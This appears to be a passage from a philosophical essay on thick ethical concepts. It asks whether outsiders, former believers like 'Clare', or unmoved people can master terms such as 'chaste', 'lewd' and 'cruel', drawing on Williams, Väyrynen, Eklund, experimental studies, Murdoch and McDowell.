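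The other main objection is that the supposedly descriptive words may themselves be evaluative. A temptation is usually something a person should resist, and harm is bad for whoever suffers it. Elstein and Hurka count the evil of the harm as an evaluation, and they could split "temptation" again, into an attraction and the judgement that giving in to it would be bad. Nobody has shown that such splitting would end in words with no evaluation in them. Kirchin thinks many concepts are neither clearly evaluative nor clearly descriptive. The Internet Encyclopedia replies for the separabilists that a language may lack the words for a correct analysis, so our failure to state one doesn't show that none exists.

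This objection bears more on whether thick concepts can be split into description and evaluation than on whether outsiders can master them. An outsider who knows what insiders regard as harmful and tempting can use "harm" and "temptation" as they do, whether or not the meaning of either word can be split this way.

### Predicting a verdict and judging an act

Elstein and Hurka distinguish a word's intended extension from its actual extension. The acts a community intends to pick out with "courageous" depend on what its members believe is good, while the acts that really are courageous depend on what is actually good.

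They take nepotism, for example, to involve preferring one's children's happiness to strangers' more strongly than is appropriate. Suppose one community thinks that, from a parent's point of view, a child's happiness is worth 10 times as much as a stranger's, and another thinks it is worth 30 times as much. A father who values his daughter's happiness 20 times as much as a stranger's is nepotistic according to the first community but not the second. An outsider who knows these numbers can predict both verdicts without having any opinion of her own about how much parents should favor their children. But to know whether the father *is* nepotistic, she needs to know the right ratio.

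If the analysis is correct, an outsider who knows what insiders count as good and how much they value it, including how they fill in any details that the word's meaning leaves open, can predict how they will use the word. She need not share their values. In principle, she need not even imagine sharing them, which Williams thought an observer had to do. She is not detached, however, because she has studied what insiders value as well as which acts they praise. In practice, finding out how much an officer values his honour may take all the imagination that Williams thought an observer needed.

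Knowing the insiders' values also lets her correct some of their mistakes. Suppose the officers praise the challenger's courage, and she discovers that he had secretly left both pistols unloaded. By their own standards he was not courageous, because he accepted no risk of being shot. But if the officers are wrong to think that honour is worth dying for, knowing their values will only help her repeat the mistake, and she could predict their verdicts perfectly while being wrong about every duel.

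To correct that mistake, she needs a true belief about what honour is worth. Non-cognitivists may say instead that someone who denies that the duel was courageous is mainly expressing a different attitude from the officers'. Predicting what the officers will say is the same task on either view.

A further question is whether someone can have correct evaluative beliefs without caring about what they concern. She might accept on a trusted friend's word that knowledge is good for people even when it makes them no happier. She could then correctly conclude that wanting a stranger to learn an important truth can be benevolent, without wanting strangers to learn anything herself. It is harder to see how she could acquire all her evaluative beliefs this way, since she would need a way to tell which friends to trust about what is good.

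## Do people who reject an outlook lose its concepts?

People who reject the sexual morality behind "chaste" and "lewd" usually have a good idea of what those words apply to. Oscar Wilde's attitude to "blasphemous" is a similar case. He was willing to call a short story disgusting and horrible, but when someone suggested that it was also blasphemous, he replied that "blasphemous" was not a word of his. Väyrynen (2009), in *Objectionable Thick Concepts in Denials*, uses this reply to illustrate how people refuse a thick concept because of the values that come with it. Wilde presumably still knew what other Victorians would call blasphemous.

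Philosophers call a thick concept objectionable if people ought to reject the values it embodies. So it is an ethical question which concepts are objectionable, and almost any thick concept could seem objectionable to someone. Some fundamentalists object to "tolerant" as a word of praise, and a believer in unrestrained capitalism might object to "selfish" as a criticism.

Avoiding a word does not change what it applies to. As Eklund points out, if an act is lewd, someone who won't call it lewd is only declining to state a truth.

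### What a former believer still knows

Suppose Clare grew up in a strict Catholic family and left the church at 30. Her niece asks whether an engaged couple who share a flat but not a bed are living chastely, and Clare gives the same answer the family's priest would. She may still have the concept of chastity and use it in her thinking without living by it, which Moore calls a disengaged grasp. Or she may have kept only a neutral substitute, such as "no sex outside marriage", which happens to give the right answer here. Or she may be imagining how her mother would react, and briefly taking on a sympathy she no longer feels.

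A harder case can help to tell these apart. Väyrynen describes an unmarried couple who abstain from sex but really want it, and Catholics might disagree about whether they are chaste. The neutral copy implies that they are, but doesn't explain why anyone would deny it. If Clare can follow the dispute and guess what a stricter Catholic would say about another couple, she has kept more than the copy. It is harder to tell whether she is using the concept or remembering her old sympathy. There may be no sharp difference, since applying the concept to a new case may partly involve imagining how the case looks to someone who cares about chastity.

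Clare is good evidence that people can stop endorsing an outlook and still apply its concepts. But like Hare's hard-bitten speaker, she is weak evidence about the detached outsider, because she learned which acts were chaste from people who also taught her why chastity mattered. Her skill may also go out of date. When Catholics start to argue about whether engaged couples may send each other explicit text messages, her childhood examples won't help her much unless she remembers what made those acts chaste or unchaste.

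### Is the praise part of what "chaste" means?

Most philosophers accept the Semantic View, on which a thick term's evaluation is part of its meaning and helps determine whether sentences containing it are true. "Isolde is chaste" would then be true only if Isolde's sexual restraint were good in some way. Clare thinks it isn't, so she should conclude that Isolde is not chaste and that nobody ever has been. She could still predict whom Catholics will call chaste, but she would have to think they were wrong each time.

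Eklund finds it hard to accept that objectionable concepts apply to nothing. He asks readers to imagine behaviour that people would consider a perfect example of lewdness, and expects them to agree that it is lewd, whatever they think of the word.

Väyrynen's Pragmatic View avoids this result by removing the praise from the meaning of "chaste". People often convey more than their words mean. If somebody answers a party invitation with "I have to work", the host gathers that they aren't coming, though the sentence doesn't mean that. Väyrynen thinks thick terms convey evaluations in a broadly similar way. Everyone knows that most people who call others chaste approve of sexual restraint, so a listener assumes that the speaker approves of it too. The conversation is about Isolde's conduct, and the speaker's approval becomes the topic only if somebody challenges it.

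On this view, Clare can know that Isolde is chaste but avoids saying so because listeners would assume that she approves. This view is the most favourable to mastery without endorsement, but it helps the detached outsider less than it seems to. Even if the praise isn't part of the word's meaning, what remains may not be a neutral description that anybody could learn. Väyrynen suggests that whatever is chaste must signal some dedication to not being sexually provocative, but he doesn't claim that everything that does so is chaste. His view also allows for embedded evaluations, so a person might still need to know which goals are worth a risk in order to tell which acts are courageous.

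### Why objectors avoid "Isolde isn't chaste"

Väyrynen's main evidence is how people like Clare talk. She won't say "Isolde is chaste", which either view can explain. But she is also reluctant to say any of the following:

- "Isolde isn't chaste."
- "Is Isolde chaste?"
- "If Isolde is chaste, so is Tristan."

None of these implies that Isolde is chaste. If "chaste" meant something like "sexually restrained, and good for it", then Clare should be happy to say that Isolde isn't chaste, just as people who don't believe in witches are happy to say that their neighbour isn't one. Background information, however, survives negation. "Susan regrets not inviting Paula" and "Susan doesn't regret not inviting Paula" both convey that Paula wasn't invited. The praise in "chaste" seems to survive negation too, which suggests that it isn't part of what speakers ordinarily assert with the word.

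Clare has a similar problem when she wants to disagree with someone. Suppose the Pope calls an unmarried couple chaste. Their neighbour might reply that they often have sex, and a stricter Catholic might reply that they want to. Neither dispute matters to Clare, because she objects to the idea that abstinence is good. Väyrynen thinks she could say that abstinence isn't chaste, because there is nothing good about it, or, less clearly, that it may well be chaste but is no better for that. These replies give opposite answers to whether abstinence is chaste, so how objectors express their disagreement doesn't settle what they think the word applies to.

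A second kind of evidence comes from sentences in which the speaker sets aside the usual evaluation. Clare could say that whether or not Isolde is chaste, her restraint doesn't make her any better. In Eklund's example, someone complains that this year's carnival was fun but not lewd, and hopes that next year's will be. If "lewd" meant "bad for being sexually explicit", this would be a strange hope. However, many people who want a lewd carnival want it to shock the prudish. They have reversed the evaluation, but they still need a good idea of what the prudish object to.

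### Replies to the pragmatic view

Kyle's *How Are Thick Terms Evaluative?* defends the Semantic View. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he explains the negation by comparing it with "not happy". Strictly, a person who isn't happy may be neither happy nor unhappy, but listeners usually take the phrase to mean "unhappy". "Isolde isn't chaste" similarly suggests that she is unchaste, which Clare doesn't want to suggest about anyone. Kyle thinks the question and the conditional imply that Isolde might be chaste, which Clare has ruled out. This last point is convincing, because people who don't believe in witches also avoid asking whether their neighbour is one.

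Felka and Franzén's *Thick Terms and Secondary Contents* offers one explanation for all these cases. Listeners expect speakers to be as informative as they can. Someone who thought nobody was lewd could say so, which would be more informative than "Mick isn't lewd". By talking only about Mick, the speaker suggests that other people are lewd.

These explanations seem to imply that Clare could comfortably say "Nobody is chaste", since that accuses no one in particular and doesn't suggest that anyone else is chaste. But most listeners would take it as a remark about how much sex people have, and Clare would probably avoid it too. This favours Väyrynen slightly. Some atheists do say that nothing is sinful, but they may be objecting to the theology in "sinful" as much as to the condemnation.

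Felka and Franzén also argue against two views close to Väyrynen's. On one, the evaluation in "lewd" is an extra attached to the word by convention, like the surprise in "even Mick came". But a speaker can remove the surprise by leaving out "even", while English has no obvious word that means "lewd" without the condemnation. On the other view, someone who uses "lewd" presupposes that sexual explicitness is bad. Speakers can normally put a presupposition into an if-clause, as in "If Paula wasn't invited, Susan will regret it." But "If sexual overt behaviour is bad in some way, then Mick is lewd" sounds wrong. Väyrynen's own view is looser than either, so it is harder to refute this way. The lack of a neutral word for "lewd" also makes it less likely that objectors rely on a neutral copy of the concept.

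Eklund is sympathetic to some of Väyrynen's evidence but thinks, for several reasons, that it doesn't settle the matter. He suggests that a thick term's meaning might include an evaluation, and that using the term might also convey that the speaker endorses that evaluation. Clare's reluctance to use "chaste" in any sentence might be due only to the endorsement. This doesn't by itself explain how she can say that Isolde may be chaste but is no better for it, since that sentence denies the evaluation as well as the endorsement.

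Eklund also asks when another community's word would mean the same as ours. If they applied "athletic" to the same people as we do but never used it as praise, they would still seem to mean the same by it. But they would seem to mean something else by "good" if they applied it to the same things as we do but used it to condemn them. He thinks "lewd" is more like "good", though he admits that such thought experiments are speculative. If he is right, a community that dropped the condemnation would no longer have the concept, only a neutral copy of it. Clare's case is less clear, because she learned the word from people who still use it as they always did.

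In *Thickness and Evaluation*, his review of Väyrynen's book, Eklund (2014) argues that even if the Pragmatic View is true, some properties may be accessible only to people with a certain outlook. If lewdness is such a property, everyone else would refer to it indirectly, by belonging to a community in which some people have, or once had, that outlook. He compares this with overhearing the name "Bob" and then using it to talk about Bob. Someone can use a word correctly in this sense without being able to tell what it applies to, as drivers do when they ask a mechanic about the head gasket. So objectors' ability to talk about lewdness doesn't show that they have mastered the concept. Mastery would also require them to classify new cases correctly without asking someone who has the outlook.

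Kirchin is among those who think that a thick concept can be evaluative without being positive or negative, as Väyrynen notes in *Thick Concepts and Underdetermination*. Väyrynen sets such views aside, and his evidence concerns only praise and condemnation. On Kirchin's view, Clare could stop praising chastity altogether and still be evaluating people when she sorts them into chaste and unchaste. That would make it easier to keep the concept after rejecting the outlook. But evaluation would then be a much weaker requirement, which an outsider might meet without valuing anything that insiders value.

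Thrasymachus, a character in Plato's *Republic*, may be Väyrynen's strongest example of someone who keeps a concept while rejecting its usual evaluation. He holds that justice is whatever serves the ruler's interest. He despises justice, but he clearly means to discuss the same thing as the people who praise it. If he had lost the concept, he and Socrates would be discussing different things.

Väyrynen also observes that a person may withhold a word because it doesn't apply, or because it does apply but using it would give the wrong impression. This makes it harder for a detached outsider to learn from a mixed community. When Clare says nothing about a dance that everyone else calls lewd, the outsider can't tell whether she disagrees about the dance or just dislikes the word.

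### Experiments on taking the evaluation back

Since 2020, experimenters have tested whether ordinary speakers can use a thick term and then withdraw the evaluation. Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, recruited 868 native English speakers and kept the 779 who passed a short training round on what a contradiction is. In a typical example, Sally says that Amy's behaviour was rude but adds that she isn't saying anything negative about it. Participants rated whether Sally contradicts herself, from 1 ("definitely not") to 9 ("definitely yes").

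For comparison, other participants read sentences that withdrew something the speaker had only suggested, such as one that said "Zoe ate some of the cookies" but denied that this meant she left any. Others read sentences that withdrew part of a word's meaning, such as one that called something a couch but denied that this made it furniture. The average ratings were as follows.

| What the speaker took back | Average rating |
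|---|---|
| A suggestion that depends on the situation | 2.70 |
| A suggestion that people usually draw from the words | 3.04 |
| Praise, from a positive thick term for behaviour | 5.98 |
| Praise, from a positive thick term for character | 6.22 |
| Criticism, from a negative thick term for behaviour | 7.29 |
| Criticism, from a negative thick term for character | 7.21 |
| Part of a word's meaning | 7.33 |

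For behaviour, "cruel" scored 8.05, about the same as "couch" at 8.07. "Generous" scored 6.23 and "honest" 5.12. Willemsen and Reuter conclude that their results favour the Semantic View, because withdrawing the evaluation was nearly as contradictory as withdrawing part of a word's meaning. They add that the results don't rule out every pragmatic view.

Väyrynen replies in his Stanford Encyclopedia entry that his own view predicts the same thing. He agrees that it sounds bad to call Isolde chaste and immediately deny that this is praise. He thinks speakers can set the evaluation aside only in less direct ways, such as with "whether or not", which the experiment didn't test. The experiment also left out words connected with religion and sexual morality, to avoid evaluations that many participants might reject. This was sensible for studying thick terms in general, but we can infer little from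 the results about "chaste" or "blasphemous". Nearly everybody disapproves of cruelty, so hardly anyone in the study would have had Clare's reasons for taking the evaluation back.

Baumgartner, Willemsen and Reuter (2022) found in *The polarity effect of evaluative language* that praise was also easier to withdraw than criticism when the words were simply "good" and "bad". The lower scores for words like "generous" are therefore hard to use as evidence for the Pragmatic View. If people can partly withdraw the praise in "good", whose meaning contains little except praise, then being able to withdraw praise doesn't show that it wasn't part of a word's meaning.

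Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference*, tried a stronger way of withdrawing the evaluation. Each of 700 native English speakers read one sentence in which a speaker applied a word to someone's behaviour, denied saying anything positive or negative, and claimed to be speaking in "a fully neutral way". Participants rated whether the speaker had contradicted herself on a scale from 1 to 9. Ratings for positive thick terms averaged 4.90, close to the midpoint, but participants were sharply divided. Few chose the middle of the scale, and the most common answers were 1 and 9. Ratings for negative thick terms averaged well above the midpoint.

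Willemsen and colleagues attribute the difference to what people expect of one another. A cashier who gives the right change is honest, but hardly deserves praise for it. In a second experiment, 340 people rated how behaviour compared with their expectations, again on a nine-point scale. Ratings for negative terms were on average 1.66 points from "exactly what I expect", compared with 0.91 for positive terms. In a third experiment, which used short stories, participants thought a positive term carried little or no praise when the person had only met expectations.

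This plausibly explains how people can call someone honest without praising them. But it doesn't show that they can do so after rejecting the value of honesty, because a customer who takes the cashier's honesty for granted would still be angry if the cashier cheated them.

It is also unclear how general the difference between positive and negative words is. *Thickness is more than affective valence* (2026) used the withdrawal task, fill-in-the-gap tests and word associations to compare thick terms in English, Dutch and Italian with descriptive words that people find equally pleasant or unpleasant. Thick terms behaved differently from the matched descriptive words, but there was no reliable difference between positive and negative thick terms. So thick terms seem more closely tied to evaluation than other words with pleasant or unpleasant associations. The contrast between "generous" and "cruel",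 however, may depend on the language, the words or the task.

None of these experiments asked anyone to apply a thick concept to a new case. They show what speakers can say without seeming to contradict themselves, but someone who can't call an act cruel neutrally might still be able to tell which acts are cruel. A more direct test would be to ask practising Catholics, former Catholics and people with no religious background to judge whether the same unfamiliar acts are chaste. If the former Catholics did as well as the practising ones, that would be good evidence that a person can stop endorsing an outlook without losing its concepts. The third group's results would be more informative about outsiders, though most people with no religious background still know something about why Catholics value chastity.

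### Williams's hypertraditional society

Williams thought that people who reflect on their way of life can lose more than their confidence in it. He imagined a "hypertraditional" society whose members are very alike, hardly ever reflect on what they do, and make ethical judgements using only thick concepts. Williams allowed that many of these judgements are true and that the members know they are. A woman in such a society might know that her neighbour is chaste much as she knows that he is left-handed.

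One day she asks whether her people are right to live as they do. Williams thinks she needs thin concepts such as "good" and "right" to ask this, and that people acquire them by reflecting. The question may make her doubt her old concepts and stop thinking of people as chaste or unchaste at all. If she no longer has the concept, she can no longer know that her neighbour is chaste. She loses this knowledge without forgetting anything about his behaviour or discovering that her old belief was false. This is what Williams means when he says that in ethics "reflection can destroy knowledge".

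The argument depends on Clare losing the concept, and the Stanford Encyclopedia questions whether she would. People who lose their traditional convictions may keep the old concept but use it for a new purpose, perhaps to criticize where they once used it to praise. Or they may set it aside as unsuitable for describing the world as they now see it. But someone who has set a concept aside can usually use it again, as Clare does when her niece asks about the engaged couple.

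Williams also has to assume that the members could have thick concepts without thin ones. If nobody can grasp "chaste" without some idea of what is good, as many analyses of thick concepts imply, then the woman had thin concepts before she began to reflect, and so she could conclude that chastity is bad without losing the concept.

The Semantic View and the Pragmatic View both make it difficult for reflection to destroy knowledge in this way. Suppose the woman is right that there is nothing good about chastity. On the Semantic View, it was never true that her neighbour was chaste, so she never knew it, and reflection has only exposed her mistake. On the Pragmatic View, it is still true that he is chaste, and she can still know it while thinking no better of him. Williams needs a position between these two views, on which the old judgement was true but only people who live by the concept can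 make it. Moore defends something like this, but also allows that an outsider with a disengaged grasp can recognise when the concept applies. So even if the woman has lost ethical knowledge, she need not have lost her mastery of the concept's extension.

Williams's claim is more convincing about a society than about one person. The woman remembers what chastity was for and could teach her children to recognise it. But she has little reason to, and her grandchildren may know the word only from old songs. They could still use it to refer to whatever their ancestors meant, as Eklund suggests, but they would have trouble saying whether it applied to anyone they knew. To learn that, they would have to study their ancestors' values as an anthropologist studies a foreign community, but with no one left to correct them.

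## Does a virtuous person see something that an unmoved person misses?

Clare can still tell who is chaste, though she no longer thinks chastity is worth anything. The doctor who breaks bad news in the corridor, by contrast, agrees that doing so is cruel but does it anyway. Murdoch and McDowell thought that people who act well see their situation differently from people who don't. If they are right, the doctor is missing something about the patient, and so may misjudge some cases of cruelty.

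### Murdoch's mother-in-law

Murdoch's best-known example is a mother, M, who thinks her son has married beneath him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch*, M finds her daughter-in-law, D, brusque, sometimes rude and "always tiresomely juvenile", but is too well-mannered to show it. Murdoch then supposes that D has moved away or died, so M's opinion can no longer affect how she treats D. M begins to suspect that she has been jealous and snobbish. She tries to look at D afresh, and over time D comes to seem "not vulgar but refreshingly simple", spontaneous rather than undignified, and youthful rather than juvenile.

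Murdoch wanted an example without outward action because many philosophers of her time thought that morality was about choosing and acting. *The Sovereignty of Good* compares their picture to a visit to a shop, where the customer inspects the goods objectively and then picks something. M makes no such choice, and her behaviour was faultless all along, but it still seems to matter that she stopped despising D.

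Jamieson (2020), in *The Case of M and D in Context*, points out that M exchanges one set of thick concepts for another without getting any new information about D. If D used to sing while washing up, M remembers the same singing but now hears it as high-spirited instead of noisy. If her new view is accurate, M had been misapplying "vulgar" and "noisy" for years, even though she was a fluent speaker who certainly cared about vulgarity.

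So someone can care about what a concept marks and still apply it badly, and in M's case caring may have made things worse. A visitor with no feelings about either woman might quickly have found D refreshing. The example is better evidence that jealousy and snobbery distort judgement than that love improves it.

Murdoch did think that love improves perception. She took the word "attention" from the French philosopher Simone Weil and used it to mean "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality". The plumber isn't jealous, but he has no reason to keep looking at D if his first impression is wrong. However, Murdoch stipulates that M's new view is true, and she recognises that it might not have been. A mother-in-law desperate for a happy family could talk herself into finding real rudeness refreshing, and she would describe her change of heart just as M does.

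In *Iris Murdoch*, Gomes distinguishes two senses of "moral vision", which could mean either seeing moral things or seeing in a way that is itself moral. M's second look at D may be moral in both senses. She deserves credit for looking again, and she then sees qualities that D really has. The plumber deserves no credit for his look, but he could see the same qualities.

Murdoch also thought that people go on learning a concept long after they can use the word. A child who hears that Mary's lamb loved Mary and followed her to school understands "love" in one sense. Jamieson adds the example of a former lover who follows Mary around against her wishes. By the age of 40, most people would call that obsession. This learning changes which cases a person counts as love, so it is part of mastering the concept's extension.

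The philosopher Kieran Setiya uses this idea to answer the objection that somebody could apply a moral concept competently and remain unmoved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he replies that Murdoch recognised two senses of knowing what a word means, and that her view relies on the deeper one. In *Murdoch on the Sovereignty of Good* (2013), he finds a theory in her work that ties possessing a concept to the norms of practical reason. On that theory, someone who fully grasped "cruel" would presumably respond to cruelty as they should.

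This is a good answer if the deeper understanding shows up in something besides the response itself, such as the ability to tell love from obsession. Otherwise the unmoved person lacks deep understanding only because of how Setiya defines it. But telling love from obsession doesn't obviously require a loving nature, since Mary may have learned the difference from fear.

Stanley Cavell doubted that M's case generalises. He thought she had overcome her snobbery about one person without changing more deeply, whereas Jamieson thinks M's humility and fresh use of familiar words amount to a real transformation. As far as mastery is concerned, M's judgment of the next young woman would settle the disagreement. If her son remarried and she found his second wife vulgar for the same bad reasons, she would have corrected a mistake about D but learned little about vulgarity.

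### From kind acts to a kind of knowledge

Murdoch influenced McDowell, who argued for something similar in "Virtue and Reason". The argument goes roughly as follows.

1. A kind person reliably acts kindly when the situation requires it, and does so because the situation requires it.
2. So on each occasion the kind person notices that the situation requires it. Kindness therefore involves a reliable sensitivity to such requirements, which McDowell counts as a form of knowledge.
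3. Noticing the requirement is the kind person's entire reason for acting.
4. So the sensitivity fully explains the kind person's kind acts.
5. A virtue is the state that explains the acts in which a person shows it.
6. So kindness is the sensitivity.
7. So nobody who fails to do the kind thing has perceived the situation exactly as a kind person would.

The first step excludes blind instinct. McDowell's example is a lioness defending her cubs, whom people call courageous only in a loose sense. The third step excludes someone who visits a sick colleague but wouldn't have gone without the prospect of a good reputation. The last step follows because, if two people could perceive a situation in exactly the same way and only one of them acted, something besides perception would have to explain the difference, and kindness would then be the sensitivity plus that extra thing.

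The weak point is the move from the third step to the fourth, because a person's reason for acting may not fully explain why they act. McDowell admits this in a note. Two people can have the same reason while only one acts on it, perhaps because the other is in a state that stops reasons from having their usual effect. One could then say that virtue is the sensitivity together with freedom from such states. McDowell prefers to say that these states prevent a person from fully achieving the virtuous view. But he says his discussion of failures to act is meant only to suggest that such failures are no ground for dismissing the theory out of hand, and the seventh step asserts much more than that.

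The sensitivity also differs from mastery of the concept "kind". McDowell says that a kind person need not have that concept, and may simply think of each kind act as "the thing to do". A more articulate observer can sort the acts into kind ones, fair ones and brave ones. So a thoroughly kind man might be very bad at saying whether a character in a novel was kind, and the argument doesn't require the observer to be kind. Even if the seventh step is true, it concerns what an unmoved person fails to perceive about their own situation, and we would need a further argument to show that they would misapply the word.

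McDowell sets a very high standard for perceiving correctly. Suppose a boy will be upset if he loses the last place on a school trip, but his teacher has promised it to someone else. A teacher who is sensitive only to feelings will get this wrong, so real kindness has to include a sense of fairness. McDowell concludes that nobody fully has one virtue without having them all, and that the virtues are aspects of a single sensitivity. Hardly anyone has that sensitivity, so most people who act kindly, like the unmoved person, fall short of the virtuous person's perception.

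### Seeing which fact matters

Many philosophers would object that perceiving how the world is can't get anybody to act without a desire. On this view, called Humean after David Hume, the kind person perceives a plain fact, such as that a friend is in trouble, and also wants to help friends in trouble. An unkind person can perceive exactly the same fact and do nothing, because they lack that desire.

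McDowell accepts part of this. Suppose someone misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend. Concern for the friend and knowledge that the friend is in trouble are enough to make sense of the action. But they would also explain the action of someone who went despite thinking it was the wrong thing to do.

In *Virtue, Reason, and Principle*, Wallace (1991) illustrates the problem with the example of a driver who stops to push a stranger's car out of a snowbank. Concern for people in need explains why the driver stops. It would explain stopping equally well if the driver were taking a badly injured friend to hospital, but then stopping would be wrong.

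A virtuous driver with an injured passenger also knows that the stranger is stuck, but the injury stands out more. McDowell calls this a perception of salience. He thinks a person's whole conception of how to live shows in which facts stand out to them, and that no set of rules could replace that conception. Like Aristotle, he thinks generalisations about how to live hold only for the most part. However subtle a code someone wrote, cases would turn up in which following it mechanically seemed wrong even to them.

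If virtuous people followed a code, with rules such as "help friends before strangers", a Humean could say that their commitment to the rule was a desire and that they perceived only who was a friend. McDowell argues that without a code, nobody can describe a virtuous person's commitment independently of how particular situations strike that person. So nobody can separate the commitment from the perception to leave a neutral perception that an unmoved person could share.

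Wallace is not convinced by McDowell's case against principles, and thinks it is too early to give up on them. But Humeans may not need morality to be codifiable. Sinhababu (2016), in *Virtue, Desire, and Silencing Reasons*, says that he couldn't produce rules for ranking everyone by how desirable he finds them, and that it is just as hard to say what makes food delicious. Nobody concludes from this that attraction and appetite work without desire. People have so many conflicting desires that no neat set of rules fits the resulting preferences. Moral concerns could resist codification for the same reason.

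McDowell thinks that moral concerns are harder than hunger to understand from outside. Anyone can see why a hungry person looks for food, but to make full sense of what virtuous people do, we have to comprehend "essentially from within" how they view particular situations. Yet he explains in a note that "essentially" leaves room for someone who appreciates what it is like to be inside a way of thinking without being inside it, provided that way of thinking is close enough to their own. Such a sympathetic outsider could comprehend a kind driver's view without sharing it, know that the injury comes first, and therefore say what a kind driver would do.

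### Silenced reasons

McDowell also claims that when a situation clearly requires something, the virtuous person doesn't weigh the reasons against doing it. In his view, the requirement silences those reasons rather than outweighing them. Courageous people know they might die, and they care about their own survival, but when courage requires them to stay, they don't see the danger as any reason to run.

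Vigani (2019), in *Virtuous Construal*, gives the example of a man who drops a hundred-dollar bill without noticing. A virtuous woman walking behind him returns it and never considers keeping it. A vicious woman sees a chance to be a hundred dollars richer. Other people judge that they ought to return the money but want to keep it. Aristotelians call such people continent, or self-controlled, if they resist the temptation and incontinent if they give in.

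McDowell uses silencing to explain how virtue differs from self-control. If the virtuous woman weighed the hundred dollars against the man's loss, she would presumably feel some inclination to keep the money, and would be a self-controlled person with weak temptations. He concludes that tempted people don't fully share her perception, because desire has clouded theirs.

On Vigani's account, their view is cloudy because they focus on too much. They see that the man hasn't noticed his loss, and they recognise that only this should matter to them. But they also dwell on how much he dropped and how easily they could pocket it. They see every fact that the virtuous woman sees and agree with her about what they ought to do. Someone whose view is cloudy in this way could still write an advice column without making any mistakes about which acts were honest.

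Many philosophers find silencing implausible. Blackburn complains that it suggests a "god-like nature" that nobody has. Critics particularly object to McDowell's claim that nothing a person gives up for the sake of virtue is a genuine loss. Jeffrey Seidman imagines a shopkeeper who can save the business that supports his family only by acting dishonestly. He has struggled to keep it going, and it would be odd if closing it stopped being a loss as soon as honesty required it. Vigani replies that things can be worthwhile in more than one way, so the shopkeeper can accept that his life will be less desirable in one respect without seeing this as any reason to cheat.

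In *Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction between Virtue and Self-Control*, Haug (2022) agrees with the critics that silencing is the wrong ideal for human beings. Some of these critics still want to distinguish sharply between virtue and self-control. They hold that virtuous people may mourn what they give up but never feel tempted to keep it. Haug thinks this position is unstable because people who are sad about losing something tend to want to keep it. If he is right, virtue and self-control differ at most in degree.

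That would also remove much of McDowell's reason for thinking that virtuous and self-controlled people perceive different things. They could see the dropped bill the same way and differ only in how much they wanted it.

Sinhababu accepts that silencing happens but explains it without a special kind of perception. People don't weigh options that they know they won't take. A lecturer who has to supervise an exam on the night of a party knows he won't abandon his students, so he may think of the party wistfully, much as if it were on another continent.

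Reasons can also be silenced in people who are acting badly. When Sinhababu ate meat, he didn't weigh the animals' suffering against the taste of sausage, even while he was thinking about that suffering and recognised it as bad. If he describes himself correctly, he knew what was wrong with eating meat and it made no difference to him. McDowell would have to say that Sinhababu didn't fully appreciate what was wrong with it.

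### Seeing what a friend needs and feeling nothing

People can also fail to act even when nothing tempts them to do otherwise. Suppose Leah has been depressed for months, and her friend Owen rings to say his brother has died. She knows he shouldn't be alone tonight, that he won't ask her to come, and that it would help if she sat in his kitchen while he talked. If her sister asked what a kind friend would do, Leah would say that a kind friend would go round with some food. She believes she ought to go, but she feels no pull to and stays in bed.

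McDowell borrows Aristotle's explanation that a desire to do something else clouds a person's appreciation of what they perceive. This doesn't fit Leah well, because depression has taken desires away from her, and she doesn't much want to stay in bed either. McDowell mentions distracting desires only as one example of what can get in the way, so he could say that depression is another. Leah would then see that Owen needs company, but less clearly than a kind person would.

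It is hard to find independent evidence that Leah's view is clouded. People with cataracts misread the letters on an optician's chart, but Leah gives good advice, and might even notice that her sister's plan to bring six cousins would be too much for Owen. If the only sign of clouding is that she doesn't go, then McDowell has assumed what he needed to show, that anyone who perceives clearly will act.

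He could point out that Leah's experience has changed since a year ago. She may say that she knows Owen's grief matters but that it doesn't *seem* to matter, as if she were reading about a stranger. But the change may be in her feelings rather than in what she understands about Owen. Sinhababu observes that an injured man affects a kind person more if she can hear his moans than if she watches him through a soundproof window, even when her beliefs about him are the same. Owen's grief may likewise have become less vivid to Leah without her losing any information about it.

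On the alternative in McDowell's note, virtue is the sensitivity plus freedom from states that obstruct it. This view handles Leah's case better because it allows that she sees everything a kind person sees. It is also fairer to her, since she may well be a kind person who is ill.

Humeans have a more general argument that cases like Leah's are possible. A belief should change to fit the world, whereas a desire moves people to change the world to fit it. If these are two separate states, a person could have either without the other. Little (1997), in *Virtue as knowledge*, deals with objections of this kind from the philosophy of mind.

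A defender of McDowell can answer that one state could, without contradiction, be like a belief about one thing and like a desire about another. Leah's seeing Owen's grief as a reason to visit him would be like a belief about Owen, because it would be mistaken if he were fine. It would also be like a desire about her evening, because it would go unsatisfied until she reached his door.

But the possibility of such a state doesn't show that kind people are in it, or that Leah has lost all of it. If she has kept everything that depends on how Owen is, and lost only the motivation that would have got her out of bed, then belief and motivation are separable after all. A defender could insist that she is now in a different, weaker state, but that state still seems to be enough for her to tell her sister what would be kind.

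### Does caring help people to see, or is it part of seeing?

The claim that caring matters to moral perception can be causal or constitutive. The causal claim is that people who don't care notice less. The constitutive claim is that caring is part of seeing, so someone who doesn't care hasn't fully seen the situation, however much they have noticed.

Sinhababu accepts the causal claim and uses it against McDowell. He compares a hungry person who sees ripe strawberries with a kind person who sees a pedestrian with a broken leg. Hunger directs attention to the strawberries and ways of getting them, just as kindness directs attention to the injured man and ways of calling an ambulance. Neither person will notice whether the birds are singing. The hungry person gets impatient with a slow queue, and the kind person with a phone that is slow to start. Someone who has just eaten might ignore the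 strawberries, and a callous person might ignore the man. Since McDowell himself explains hunger by desire, Sinhababu thinks it is simpler to explain kindness the same way.

This accounts for much of what Murdoch and McDowell describe. A kind guest at a party notices a newcomer standing alone, while an indifferent guest may honestly say afterwards that everyone seemed to be having a good time. But if the host later asks whether it was unkind to leave the newcomer alone, the indifferent guest may well give the right answer. If the causal claim is right, then, an unmoved person has more trouble noticing cases than judging them once someone points them out.

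People can also pay close attention for reasons unrelated to kindness. Sinhababu says that a callous person might consider robbing the injured man, and a thief has good reason to notice a broken leg. A swindler who preys on widowers has to know who is lonely and which remark will hurt. Someone who enjoys cruelty needs to notice what distresses people, and may know that what they are doing is cruel. Such attention will have gaps, since the swindler has little reason to learn what would comfort a widower with no money.

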